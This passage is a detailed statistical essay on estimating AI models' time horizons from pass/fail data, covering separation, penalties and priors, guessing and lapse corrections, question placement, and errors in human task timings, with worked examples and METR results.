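This fit can also shorten a model's horizon when the model does better. If the model had solved one more 16-minute question, its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 3.0 to 2.6 minutes and its 80 percent horizon from 59 seconds to 37. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so an extra success on a long question also changes the curve at shorter lengths. Here it makes the curve shallower, which moves the 50 and 80 percent points to shorter tasks. With all 120 questions, the same extra success raises the 50 percent horizon slightly, to about 3.0 minutes, and lowers the 80 percent horizon by only two or three seconds. METR (2026) warns that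 in its own data, better results on tasks at a model's 20 percent horizon can lower its 80 percent horizon.

Adding a few short questions fixes most of this. If the evaluator adds back the 20 one-minute questions, of which the model solved 15, the 50 percent horizon is 2.7 minutes, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.3. The half-minute and two-minute questions are still missing, but the data now include one length at which the model usually passes.

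### When a model fails everything

Now suppose that a much weaker model fails all 120 questions. The best possible log-likelihood is zero, which a curve would reach only by predicting no chance of success on any question. Curves with very different horizons can come arbitrarily close to zero. For example, one has a horizon of ten seconds and an extremely steep slope, and another has a horizon of a millionth of a second and an ordinary slope. There is no unique best fit, so the data don't determine a horizon.

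Fitting software may report a finite estimate even when the best estimate is infinite. It improves the curve step by step and stops when the gains become tiny, so the reported numbers depend on where it stops. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) estimated basketball team strengths early in a season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The best estimate of Philadelphia's strength was minus infinity, but standard software returned −19.24 with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, that standard error meant there was no evidence that Philadelphia was weaker than San Antonio, which had won 13 of 17.

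Statisticians call the underlying problem *separation*. It occurs when a rule based on the explanatory variables divides the passes from the failures, perhaps with ties at the boundary. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that at least one of the best-fitting parameters is then infinite. In *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, Vågerö and Sundberg (2004) work out the consequences for a curve with one explanatory variable. Their variable is drug dose, but the results also apply to human time.

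When a model passes every question up to some length and fails every longer one, the data are completely separated. The fitted slope is then infinite, and the horizon can be anywhere between the longest question passed and the shortest one failed. Separation is quasi-complete when results are mixed at exactly one length, with only passes at shorter lengths and only failures at longer ones. The slope is again infinite, but the horizon is at that length.

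Quasi-complete separation is a particular danger with weak models. Suppose a model solves 6 of the 20 half-minute questions and none of the longer ones. The best-fitting curve drops vertically at 30 seconds, so the 50 and 80 percent horizons are both 30 seconds, even though the model solved only 30 percent of the questions at that length. The real 50 percent horizon is almost certainly shorter.

Separation is mostly a problem of small samples. Vågerö and Sundberg calculated how often it would occur with questions at three lengths where the true success rates are 90, 50 and 10 percent. With ten questions at each length, the fitted slope would be infinite about 12 percent of the time. This falls to 1.5 percent with 20 questions and almost never happens with 50. When the slope was finite, the usual confidence intervals for the midpoint were close to accurate even with ten questions per length.

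A benchmark with thousands of questions will rarely separate completely, because one correct answer to a long question is enough to make the slope finite. But the slope may then depend heavily on that answer, which could have been a lucky guess.

### Four remedies

The statistician David Firth proposed a widely used correction in 1993. It adds a term to the log-likelihood that favours curves on which the questions are informative, meaning curves that don't predict near-certain success or failure everywhere. Firth wanted to correct a bias in small samples. Rainey and McCaskey (2021) explain in *Estimating logit models with small samples* that the ordinary method tends to put coefficients too far from zero, which makes a success curve too steep. Kosmidis and Firth later proved that the correction always gives finite coefficients and pulls the predicted probabilities toward one half.

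For the model that solved six half-minute questions, Firth's correction gives a 50 percent horizon of about 24 seconds. That is more plausible than 30 seconds, but the curve is still very steep. For the model that failed everything, the correction gives a flat curve with a success rate of 0.8 percent at every length. The coefficients are finite, but the curve never crosses 50 percent, so the evaluator still has no horizon estimate.

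A second remedy is to set a prior, a distribution over the slopes considered plausible before the test. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a default in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. They observe that a typical change in an explanatory variable seldom moves a probability from 1 to 50 percent, so their prior favours modest slopes but allows an occasional large one. It gives an estimate even under complete separation. Over the running example's range of lengths, slopes of up to about 0.7 per doubling would be ordinary under this prior, and the fitted slope of 0.82 is only slightly higher.

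The default prior is centred on a slope of zero, which is sensible when nobody knows whether a variable matters. For a time horizon, this means starting from the guess that human time has no effect on success. The prior also gives a flat curve for the model that failed everything. A prior centred on the slopes of other models tested on the same questions would be better for estimating time horizons.

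The third remedy takes that idea furthest by giving all models the same slope, which predicted unseen task families best in METR's tests. If the model with six passes has the running example's slope, its 50 percent horizon is about 7 seconds. This is less than a third of what Firth's correction gives for the same 120 results, so the estimate here depends more on the choice of remedy than on the data.

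I would trust the 7-second estimate more if the shared slope came from models with results on questions both shorter and longer than their horizons. Even then, a weak model's curve might have a different slope from a strong one's, and we couldn't tell from the weak model's results on long questions. A shared slope also doesn't give a best estimate for the model that failed every question, because the likelihood keeps increasing as the horizon shrinks toward zero.

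The fourth remedy is to report only an upper bound. If that model's horizon were above half a minute, it would have had at least an even chance on each of the twenty half-minute questions, and the chance of failing all of them would be less than one in a million. This reasoning holds for any slope, provided that success falls with human time and the questions are independent. The 95 percent upper limit would be about 4 seconds with the running example's slope, or about 0.6 seconds with the shallower slope that Hilton found for GPT-2. "Below 30 seconds" is the safest result to publish because the lower figures depend mostly on an assumed slope.

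Vågerö and Sundberg make a similar point about drug trials. If nobody responds at any dose, the trial shows only that the doses were outside the effective range, and the experimenters need to test more doses in the right direction. They also note that a prior works like extra observations, which can hide how little information the real data contain.

### Weak models in the published studies

Greenblatt left GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 out of a comparison of answer-only mathematics horizons. The collection had too few problems that take people under half a minute, so these models could not be fitted well. Greenblatt also thought that Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of human time were probably not very meaningful for such short problems, so adding more of them would not have been enough without a better way to estimate their times.

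Leaving the models out was the better choice. The oldest models in a trend strongly influence its slope, so a badly extrapolated horizon for one of them could distort the doubling time more than omitting that model would.

METR wrote its 66 short tasks so that it could include models from 2019 to 2022. Kwa and colleagues concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to suit GPT-2 and GPT-3, while most of the longer tasks take more than four minutes. The suite therefore has few tasks across a range wider than the gap between thirty seconds and a minute, and Kwa and colleagues say this limits their ability to measure horizons in that range. The answer-only horizons of most recent models fall in or near it.

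| Model | Success on tasks of 1 to 30 seconds | Success on the main suite of longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Zero assumed |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |

GPT-3.5 passed nearly all the short tasks and failed nearly all the long ones, which is close to complete separation. Its success rate must have dropped somewhere between them, but few tasks fall in that range, so the estimated horizon depends largely on the assumed logistic shape.

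GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds is based partly on assumed scores. The model's context window was too short for METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. They considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a far stronger model, scored zero on the same tasks. Removing the assumed zeros hardly changed their results.

The assumed failures for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, cut its horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes, because its shallow curve had predicted many passes on tasks of several hours. A curve with a two-second horizon and GPT-2's slope already gives less than a 10 percent chance of passing even a one-minute task, so more failures on long tasks barely change the fit.

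The estimate of GPT-2's 80 percent horizon is much less reliable. With the slope Hilton found, the horizon would be about 0.3 seconds, well below METR's shortest task.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Its shortest category is "under 15 minutes", which they converted to 3.9 minutes. The estimated horizon was 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 1.18 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, both far below the shortest task length in the data. On METR's own tasks, the same models had horizons of 6.4 and 8.6 minutes. The two estimates were much closer for OpenAI's stronger o1, whose horizon lay within the range of both sets: 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

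Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to underestimating how long the easiest bugs take humans. Extrapolation probably made it worse, because there were no one-minute bugs to show whether the weaker models really failed half of them. The low horizons for weak models also made progress look faster. The doubling time on these bugs was about 70 days, half the 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

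### METR's penalty on the slope

METR calls the penalty that flattened its curves until 3 March 2026 a mistake. Instead of simply maximising the log-likelihood, the code maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. A large β lowered the total, so the fit favoured shallower curves. The corrected code uses a C of 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

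This kind of penalty, called ridge regression, is another common remedy for separation. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) explains that analysts usually leave the curve's overall height out of the penalty so that the predicted probabilities stay correct on average. METR's formula did the same by penalising only β. The curve still predicted the right total number of passes, so the penalty tilted it around the middle of the data without moving it up or down as a whole.

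The direction of the error in the 50 percent horizon depends on whether the horizon is shorter or longer than most of the tasks. A weak model fails most tasks, so its horizon is shorter than most of them, and a shallower curve makes the estimated horizon even shorter. For a strong model, whose horizon is longer than most of the tasks, a shallower curve makes the estimate longer. Both effects appear in the running example if the evaluator uses only the long or only the short questions, then makes the slope 10 percent shallower while keeping the predicted number of passes the same.

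| Questions in the fit | 50 percent horizon | With a shallower slope | 80 percent horizon | With a shallower slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 16 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 59 seconds | 47 seconds |
| All six lengths | 2.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 52 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.5, 1 and 2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 52 seconds | 51 seconds |

METR likewise found that the penalty tended to shorten 50 percent horizons for weak models and lengthen them for strong ones, with little effect on models in between, and that it generally shortened 80 percent horizons for all models.

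Shortening the early horizons and lengthening the late ones makes progress look slightly faster than it was. The effect on METR's long-run trend was probably small, since Kwa and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the trend hardly changed. The same penalty has a larger effect in a study with fewer tasks, because the log-likelihood has less weight relative to the penalty.

### Where to put new questions

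Very easy and very hard questions provide little information about a horizon because their results are nearly certain in advance, as when a model has a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of passing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), which discusses the same problem for drug doses, recommends placing observations on the two "shoulders" of the curve, on either side of its steepest part.

Suppose an evaluator can ask at most 60 questions of a model that follows the running example's curve. The table below gives 95 percent intervals, calculated by Fieller's method, for three ways of choosing the question lengths. The first row repeats the result for the long questions alone, and the other two are calculated assuming that the model passes at exactly the rates the curve predicts.

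| Questions | Interval for the 50 percent horizon | Interval for the 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each at 4, 8 and 16 minutes | 0.005 seconds to 5.1 minutes | A billionth of a second to 2.6 minutes |
| 30 at 1 minute, 30 at 8 minutes | 1.6 to 5.1 minutes | 14 to 95 seconds |
| 45 at half a minute, 15 at 4 minutes | 1.6 to 10.9 minutes | 21 to 95 seconds |

The second choice is best for estimating the 50 percent horizon of 2.83 minutes because its questions lie equally far on either side of it. The third choice puts most questions below the 80 percent horizon of 52 seconds, which narrows the interval for that horizon but doubles the upper limit for the 50 percent horizon. An evaluator who wants to publish both horizons needs questions around each.

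Vågerö and Sundberg give more exact advice for tests with three task lengths. To estimate the midpoint and slope together, they put the middle group of tasks at the midpoint and the outer groups where the success rates are about 86 and 14 percent. In the running example, these lengths are 36 seconds, 2.8 minutes and 13.5 minutes. To estimate the slope alone, they put the outer groups further out, where the success rates are about 92 and 8 percent. In the example, those lengths are 22 seconds and 21.5 minutes.

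The right question lengths depend on the curve the evaluator is trying to measure. If β were 0.5, the first of those designs would need questions from about 5 seconds to two hours long for a three-minute horizon. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* reports a comparison by Zhu and Wong in which designs that allow for a range of possible curves did better than designs based on one guess when that guess was far off. The evaluator can spread a small first batch of questions over a wide range of lengths, fit a rough curve, and put most of the remaining questions around its crossings.

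Each crossing should also have more than a handful of questions near it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60 percent of METR's tasks of one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The post criticizes readers for drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks.

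## Lucky guesses and failures on trivial questions

The plain logistic curve does not account for the guess floor, the success rate a model can reach by luck on multiple-choice questions. It also does not account for *lapses*, which are failures on questions well within the model's ability.

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has long had to deal with both. A volunteer who must say which of two flashes was brighter will be right half the time by guessing, and will sometimes blink and miss an obvious difference. The usual success curve in that field therefore has two extra parameters. With human time as the measure of difficulty, it is

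p = γ + (1 − γ − λ) σ(β(log h − log t))

Here γ is the guess floor and λ is the lapse rate. The success rate is close to 1 − λ on very short questions, where σ is close to 1, and close to γ on very long ones, where σ is close to 0. With four answer options and a lapse rate of 2 percent, the curve falls from 98 percent to 25 percent as questions get longer. Setting γ and λ to zero gives the plain logistic curve.

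Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function* (2001) and Treutwein and Strasburger's *Fitting the psychometric function* (1999) both give the equation in this general form. The second paper traces it to Abbott's formula, which corrects insecticide trials for insects that would have died anyway. Wichmann and Hill define the threshold by the σ part alone, because guesses and lapses reflect little of the ability they want to measure. Likewise, *h* in the four-parameter curve is the human time at which σ is one half, and the pass rate there is generally not 50 percent.

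### Guessing among four options

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or picks an option at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its pass rate is 0.25 + 0.75*k*. A pass rate of 50 percent then means that *k* is one third.

In the running example, the model can answer half the questions without guessing at 2.83 minutes. It can answer a third without guessing, which is odds of 1 to 2, at 2.83 × 2^(1/β) minutes, or 5.1 minutes with a β of 1.18. Guessing therefore makes the horizon about 1.8 times longer.

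A plain logistic fit would exaggerate a little more, because the curve can't level off at 25 percent and becomes shallower instead. The table shows the expected result if the evaluator rewrote all 120 questions as multiple choice and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer.

| Form of the questions | Slope per doubling | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 0.82 | 2.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
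| Four options | 0.60 | 5.9 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Two options | 0.48 | 17 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. In the last row, its true pass rate stays above 50 percent at every length, but the fitted curve still crosses 50 percent at 17 minutes, just beyond the longest question. An evaluator who didn't look at the plot could publish that figure as an ordinary result.

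The simplest remedy is to set γ for each question to one divided by its number of options. An evaluator can also correct an average score p directly, with k = (p − γ)/(1 − γ), where k is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 64 percent on graduate-level science questions. If those questions have four options, as such questions usually do, k is about 52 percent.

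The correction assumes that a model knows either everything or nothing about a question. A model that can rule out two of the four options will be right half the time without knowing the answer. Treutwein and Strasburger acknowledge the same weakness for human subjects. Several experiments had shown that people's guessing depends on the stimulus. They also suggest estimating the floor from the data when subjects prefer some options to others. A language model that favours the first option has a floor above 25 percent if the first option is correct more often than the others.

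### Why METR could ignore guessing

Three of the five task families in METR's shortest suite are multiple choice, but the zero guess floor that Kwa and colleagues used affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 and later models passed at least 97 percent of the suite's tasks, and correcting for guessing barely changes scores that high. With four options per task, a score of 98 percent becomes 97.3 percent. GPT-2's score of 40 percent would fall to 20 percent if every task had four options, but the real correction is smaller because the suite also has fill-in-the-blank tasks. METR's longer tasks mostly require working code or a specific finding, which an agent can rarely produce by luck.

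Answer-only collections have neither protection. They rely on short answers, some only a letter or a yes or no, and the collection that Ward and colleagues used includes questions with single-token answers. The models they tested have horizons of a few minutes, so multiple-choice questions can fall on both sides of the horizon, where guesses distort the fit most. METR's multiple-choice tasks all take less than half a minute, far below the horizon of any recent agent.

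If Ward and colleagues did not correct the scores for guessing before fitting the plain logistic curve, part of GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon comes from lucky guesses. The Astra follow-up corrected for guessing when deciding which resamples to keep, so the correction is practical for this collection.

The chance of a lucky guess differs between benchmarks. Greenblatt's competition problems have numerical answers, so the success rate from guessing is close to zero, though small whole numbers are easier to guess than large ones. SHADE-Arena limits false alarms, so a model raising alarms at random would catch only about 1.5 percent of the sabotage. GPT-5.5 caught 56 percent, which can't be luck.

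### One blink

Lapses are rarer than lucky guesses but can distort a curve more. Wichmann and Hill describe a hypothetical volunteer who watches for a faint signal in six blocks of 50 trials. In the last block, which has the strongest signal, the volunteer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. This one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the lapse rate is fixed at zero. When the lapse rate is also fitted, it is estimated at 1.4 percent and the slope at 1.062.

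The same thing can happen in the running example if the evaluator adds 20 questions that take a person two seconds. If the model solves all of them, the curve hardly changes, because it already predicted 99.5 percent success on them. If the model solves only 18, the slope falls from 0.82 to 0.62 per doubling and the 80 percent horizon falls from 52 seconds to 33. The 50 percent horizon falls only from 2.83 to 2.62 minutes. The new curve predicts 81 percent success on half-minute questions, although the model solved 90 percent of them. A single failure would cut the 80 percent horizon to about 42 seconds.

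People fail trivial tasks too. METR's staff had relevant expertise but failed 13 of their 249 timed attempts at its shortest tasks, or about 5 percent.

### METR's test on Claude Opus 4.6

To measure how much failures on easy tasks affect a real model's horizon, METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, counting every task under 15 minutes as solved. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change to the data was to turn failures into successes.

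Calculated from the formula that links the two horizons, β rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The failures on short tasks had therefore lengthened the 50 percent horizon by keeping the curve shallow, whereas the failures in the running example shortened it.

The difference comes from the longest questions and tasks. In the running example, the model fails most of the 8- and 16-minute questions, and these failures keep a flatter curve from rising much at long lengths. METR has few tasks long enough to limit the curve in this way for Opus 4.6, the only model whose 50 percent horizon fell substantially when METR counted the short tasks as solved.

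Removing the long questions from the running example has the same effect. The first two rows of the table below show fits to questions of all six original lengths, and the last two show fits to only the half-minute, one-minute and two-minute questions. Each fit also includes the 20 two-second questions.

| Original questions in the fit | Two-second questions solved | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
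|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 16 minutes | 20 of 20 | 2.8 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 0.5 to 16 minutes | 18 of 20 | 2.6 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 0.5 to 2 minutes | 20 of 20 | 2.6 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 0.5 to 2 minutes | 18 of 20 | 9.1 minutes | 30 seconds |

When a test has no long questions, two failures on trivial questions more than triple the 50 percent horizon. A model is in the same position as Opus 4.6 if it answers immediately and its horizon is near the length of the longest questions in its test. GPT-6 Astra is one such model.

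METR's test shows how sensitive the logistic curve is to the failures the test removed, but those failures may not all have been lapses. Some tasks that take a person ten minutes may be hard for a model. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* makes this distinction for perception experiments. It counts errors as lapses only if they would persist however easy the task became, because mistakes on the easiest items tested can also come from low ability or from a test without easy enough items.

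### Wrong answer keys and misread formats

Some apparent lapses are the evaluator's fault. The 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* introduced the 907 competition problems. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 extract the problems and answers from PDF files without serious checks, and thinks that fewer than 98 percent of the recorded answers are likely to be right.

When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it solved 90.6 percent of all the problems and 97.6 percent of those rated 3 or lower on a ten-point difficulty scale. Wrong answer keys therefore can't affect much more than 2 percent of the easier problems, unless the model made the same mistakes when it extracted the answers as when it solved the problems. Evaluators can run this check on any answer-only benchmark with little effort. If a strong model fails an easy question even with plenty of reasoning,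 they should read the question and check its key.

Kwa and colleagues instead used human results to filter their shortest tasks. They wrote 71 tasks and dropped the 5 that more than one of their timed staff failed.

Other lapses come from the answer format. One of Greenblatt's problems gives the sine of one angle of a triangle and the cosine of another, defines the cosine of the third as a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms, and asks for the product *pq*. The cosine is 16/65, so the correct answer is 1,040. A model that answered "16/65" would fail despite having done nearly all the mathematics. With written reasoning, it could check the last instruction and correct the mistake before answering, but an answer-only response leaves no room for this.

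Format errors may also affect some models more than others. Greenblatt could start the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:", which makes it hard for them to begin with anything but a number. Other companies' models don't allow this, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. The ten solved examples in the prompt should have prevented most format errors.

One result in the post looks like a problem of this kind. On generated arithmetic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53 percent with the plain prompt and 68 percent when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. When the numbers from 1 to 100 followed the problem instead, the model's score dropped to 32 percent. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 had raised its score on competition mathematics from 46 to 53 percent. The extra numbers didn't make the arithmetic harder, so the drop probably came from how the model handled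 the prompt, but in a horizon fit it would look like a loss of ability.

Lapses matter more as models improve. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 scored at least 98 percent on four of the benchmarks, and Astra did so on ten. At such scores, wrong answer keys and format errors could account for a large part of the remaining failures, which still affect the slope of the fitted curve.

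### Estimating a lapse rate from few questions

Adding a lapse rate to the fit removes most of the distortion in the running example. With all six original lengths in the data and 18 of the 20 two-second questions solved, the best-fitting lapse rate is about 8 percent. The pass rate then crosses 50 percent at 3.0 minutes and 80 percent at 49 seconds, close to the original 2.83 minutes and 52 seconds.

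The σ part of the same curve gives longer horizons, of 3.4 minutes and 73 seconds. These are the better estimates if the failures came from wrong answer keys, because the model's answers would then have been correct. If the model really fails 8 percent of trivial questions, someone who relies on it needs the horizons from the actual pass rate. Evaluators should say which of the two kinds of horizon they are publishing.

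Wichmann and Hill tested this approach on 672,000 simulated data sets, with true lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent. When they fixed the lapse rate at zero, the fitted slope was up to 30 percent too shallow. More trials did not help, because the 95 percent confidence interval narrowed around the wrong value. With 960 trials, it often excluded the true one. When they let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6 percent, the bias almost disappeared with 480 or more trials. Fixing it at a small value such as 2 percent worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value.

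They also found that 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates with some choices of stimuli. The running example also has 120 questions, and a lapse rate of 5 percent fits its original results about as well as a lapse rate of zero, with log-likelihoods of −62.6 and −62.5. The horizon from the σ part is 3.2 minutes with the 5 percent lapse rate and 2.8 minutes with zero. The model missed two of the easiest questions, which take half a minute each, and these failures could have been lapses or the questions could have been too hard.

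Prins, a psychologist at the University of Mississippi, tried to replicate Wichmann and Hill's result in 2012 and could not, because letting the lapse rate vary still left systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a later example on the website of the curve-fitting program Palamedes Toolbox, shows how this can happen. It simulates 3,000 trials from an observer who never lapses, using stimuli too weak for near-perfect performance. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 7 and 10 percent fit the results almost equally well and differ visibly only outside the tested range, so the data add almost nothing to what the analyst assumed about the lapse rate beforehand.

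Palamedes Toolbox recommends including some trials so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. For a language model, these would be questions like the two-second ones above. Such questions distort a plain logistic fit, but they are the best evidence for a fit that includes a lapse rate. Estimating that rate precisely takes many questions, however. Two failures in 20 are compatible with a true lapse rate from about 1 to 32 percent, and measuring a rate of 2 percent to within one percentage point would take about 750 independent questions.

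The page also suggests estimating one lapse rate from several conditions together. Sharing a rate between models makes sense for wrong answer keys, which affect every model that answers correctly, but makes less sense for format errors, which depend on the model and the prompt. The analyst can also state in advance which lapse rates are plausible. Treutwein and Strasburger favour values between 0 and 5 percent and warn that fits with all four parameters free become unstable on small data sets.

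The guess floor is easier to handle because the number of options is known, but guessing makes each question less informative. If a model knows a third of the answers, an evaluator needs twice as many four-option questions as open ones to measure that share equally well, and four times as many yes-or-no questions. For a new set of short tasks, questions with numerical answers mostly avoid this problem.

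## Errors in the human times

An error in a human time puts a question at the wrong length in the fit, whereas guesses and lapses distort the pass-or-fail results. If a four-minute question has a recorded time of two minutes and the model fails it, the failure counts as one on a two-minute question. The effect on the horizons depends on whether the times are all wrong by the same factor or by different factors.

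### The same error in every time

Suppose the evaluator in the running example had recorded every question at twice its true length. The success curve would move one doubling to the right and keep its shape. The 50 percent horizon would rise from 2.83 to 5.66 minutes and the 80 percent horizon from 52 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds. Every other model tested on the same questions would also get a horizon twice as long, so the doubling time would stay the same.

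METR thinks its own times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it timed knew much less about each task than a professional doing equivalent work would.

Constant errors in the human times matter little for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes when horizons were doubling every 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take only 0.6 years longer, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. However, an estimate of how much a model can work out today without writing anything will be off by a factor of two if the human times are.

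Changing the group of people used for comparison introduces an error that varies somewhat from task to task. METR's contractors, for example, took about 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so using the contractors' times instead would lengthen some tasks far more than others.

### Random errors

Suppose the evaluator records ten of the twenty questions at each length at twice their true length and the other ten at half, and the model does equally well on both groups. The questions recorded as one minute long are then a mixture of half-minute and two-minute questions. The slope falls from 0.82 to 0.59 per doubling, and the 80 percent horizon falls from 52 seconds to 34. If the errors are a factor of 2.8 instead of two, the slope falls to 0.43 and the 80 percent horizon to 18 seconds.

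The curve flattens because the questions with the shortest recorded times tend to be longer than they appear, so the model fails more of them than it should. The questions with the longest recorded times tend to be shorter than they appear, so it passes more of them. As a rule of thumb, random errors multiply the slope by about

V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true times and E is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. Measured in doublings, V is 2.9 in the running example and E is 1 for errors of a factor of two. The rule gives a slope of 0.61, close to the fitted 0.59. It also shows that the same errors do more damage when the questions cover a narrower range of lengths.

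The table shows fits with exact times and with errors of a factor of two. The 50 percent horizon is 2.83 minutes in both fits because it lies in the middle of the question lengths, and the curve tilts around that point. When the horizon lies to one side of the middle, random errors move it as well as tilting the curve.

| Questions in the fit | 50 percent horizon, exact times | With errors | 80 percent horizon, exact times | With errors |
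|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 and 2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 11 minutes | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| All six lengths | 2.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 52 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 4, 8 and 16 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 43 seconds | 59 seconds | 2 seconds |

Strong models correspond to the first row of the table and weak models to the last, so random errors, like METR's old penalty on the slope, tend to make progress look faster than it was. The effects in the table are so large because the first and last rows cover only two doublings of true length.

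### How large the errors are

METR estimated the random error in its human times from tasks that several people had completed. It assumed that each person's time is the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for every task. About 80 percent of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length. If four independent timings of the same task were averaged, about 80 percent of the averages would be within a factor of 1.65.

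When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR checked these estimates on tasks that people later completed, and about 80 percent were within a factor of four. The errors could well be larger for tasks that still have no timings, because some of them are tasks that everyone who tried failed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of METR's tasks rely on an expert's estimate. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

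Other figures suggest somewhat larger errors. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times, whereas METR's later analysis implies about 70 percent. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's individual timings, found more extreme values than METR's log-normal model predicts, especially on the slow side. A person who gets stuck or distracted can take ten times as long as usual, but hardly anyone finishes in a tenth of the usual time.

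### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Nobody can remove the errors from METR's times, but anyone can add more. *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate", measures how a horizon changes as the errors grow and uses the trend to estimate what it would be with no errors. METR applied it as follows:

1. Decide how large the existing errors are. METR gave the logarithm of each estimated time a standard deviation of 1.05, and the logarithm of each measured time one of 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of timings. It assumed no error in its 66 shortest tasks, which had almost no influence on the results.
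2. Multiply the recorded times by random factors, so that the variance of the errors grows by a chosen multiple *m* of what was already there. METR made 200 such data sets for each value of *m*.
3. Fit the success curve to each data set and record the horizon.
4. Fit a trend of the form new horizon = original horizon × e^(cm), where *c* is how fast the logarithm of the horizon changes as noise is added.
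5. Set *m* to −1, which stands for removing all the existing errors. The corrected horizon is the original horizon × e^(−c).

In the running example, errors of a factor of two give an 80 percent horizon of 34 seconds. Adding a second round of errors of the same size lowers it to 21 seconds. Extrapolating the same proportional change in the other direction gives about 54 seconds, close to the true 52. But the evaluator has to know how large the errors are. An evaluator who assumed a factor of 2.7 instead of two would get about 90 seconds from the same data.

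For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX cut METR's 50 percent horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. When all models shared one slope, the 50 percent horizon fell by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two 50 percent horizons differed by more than three hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it. This suggests that errors in the human times caused much of the difference by flattening the curve fitted to Opus 4.6 alone.

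For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50 percent horizons, which were well inside the range of METR's tasks. The 80 percent horizons of these models were consistently too short.

METR warns against relying on the exact numbers, because SIMEX extrapolates into a region where there can be no data. When METR added about as much noise as the times already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ranged from no change to an increase of 150 percent. METR roughly estimates that correcting for errors in the times could shorten the strongest models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. It thinks 80 percent horizons should perhaps be 20 percent longer, with a plausible range of zero to 50 percent.

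A cruder check supports the same conclusion. METR lowered every human time above eight hours to eight hours, and recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent. It chose eight hours as a conservative maximum because it saw good reasons to think that several of its tasks really take at least that long.

### Reading and typing in short tasks

On tasks of a few minutes or less, people may spend much of their time on things other than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two ten-minute tasks could therefore contain 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is such a poor predictor of how difficult tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are for AI models.

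METR's usual timing setup also adds anywhere from a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt. That hardly matters for an hour-long task, but it would be longer than a two-second task itself. Kwa and colleagues therefore built a separate web application for their shortest tasks. Its timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer, so it covers only reading the question and responding. METR staff, rather than outside contractors, did these tasks, with four timings for each multiple-choice task and three for each fill-in task.

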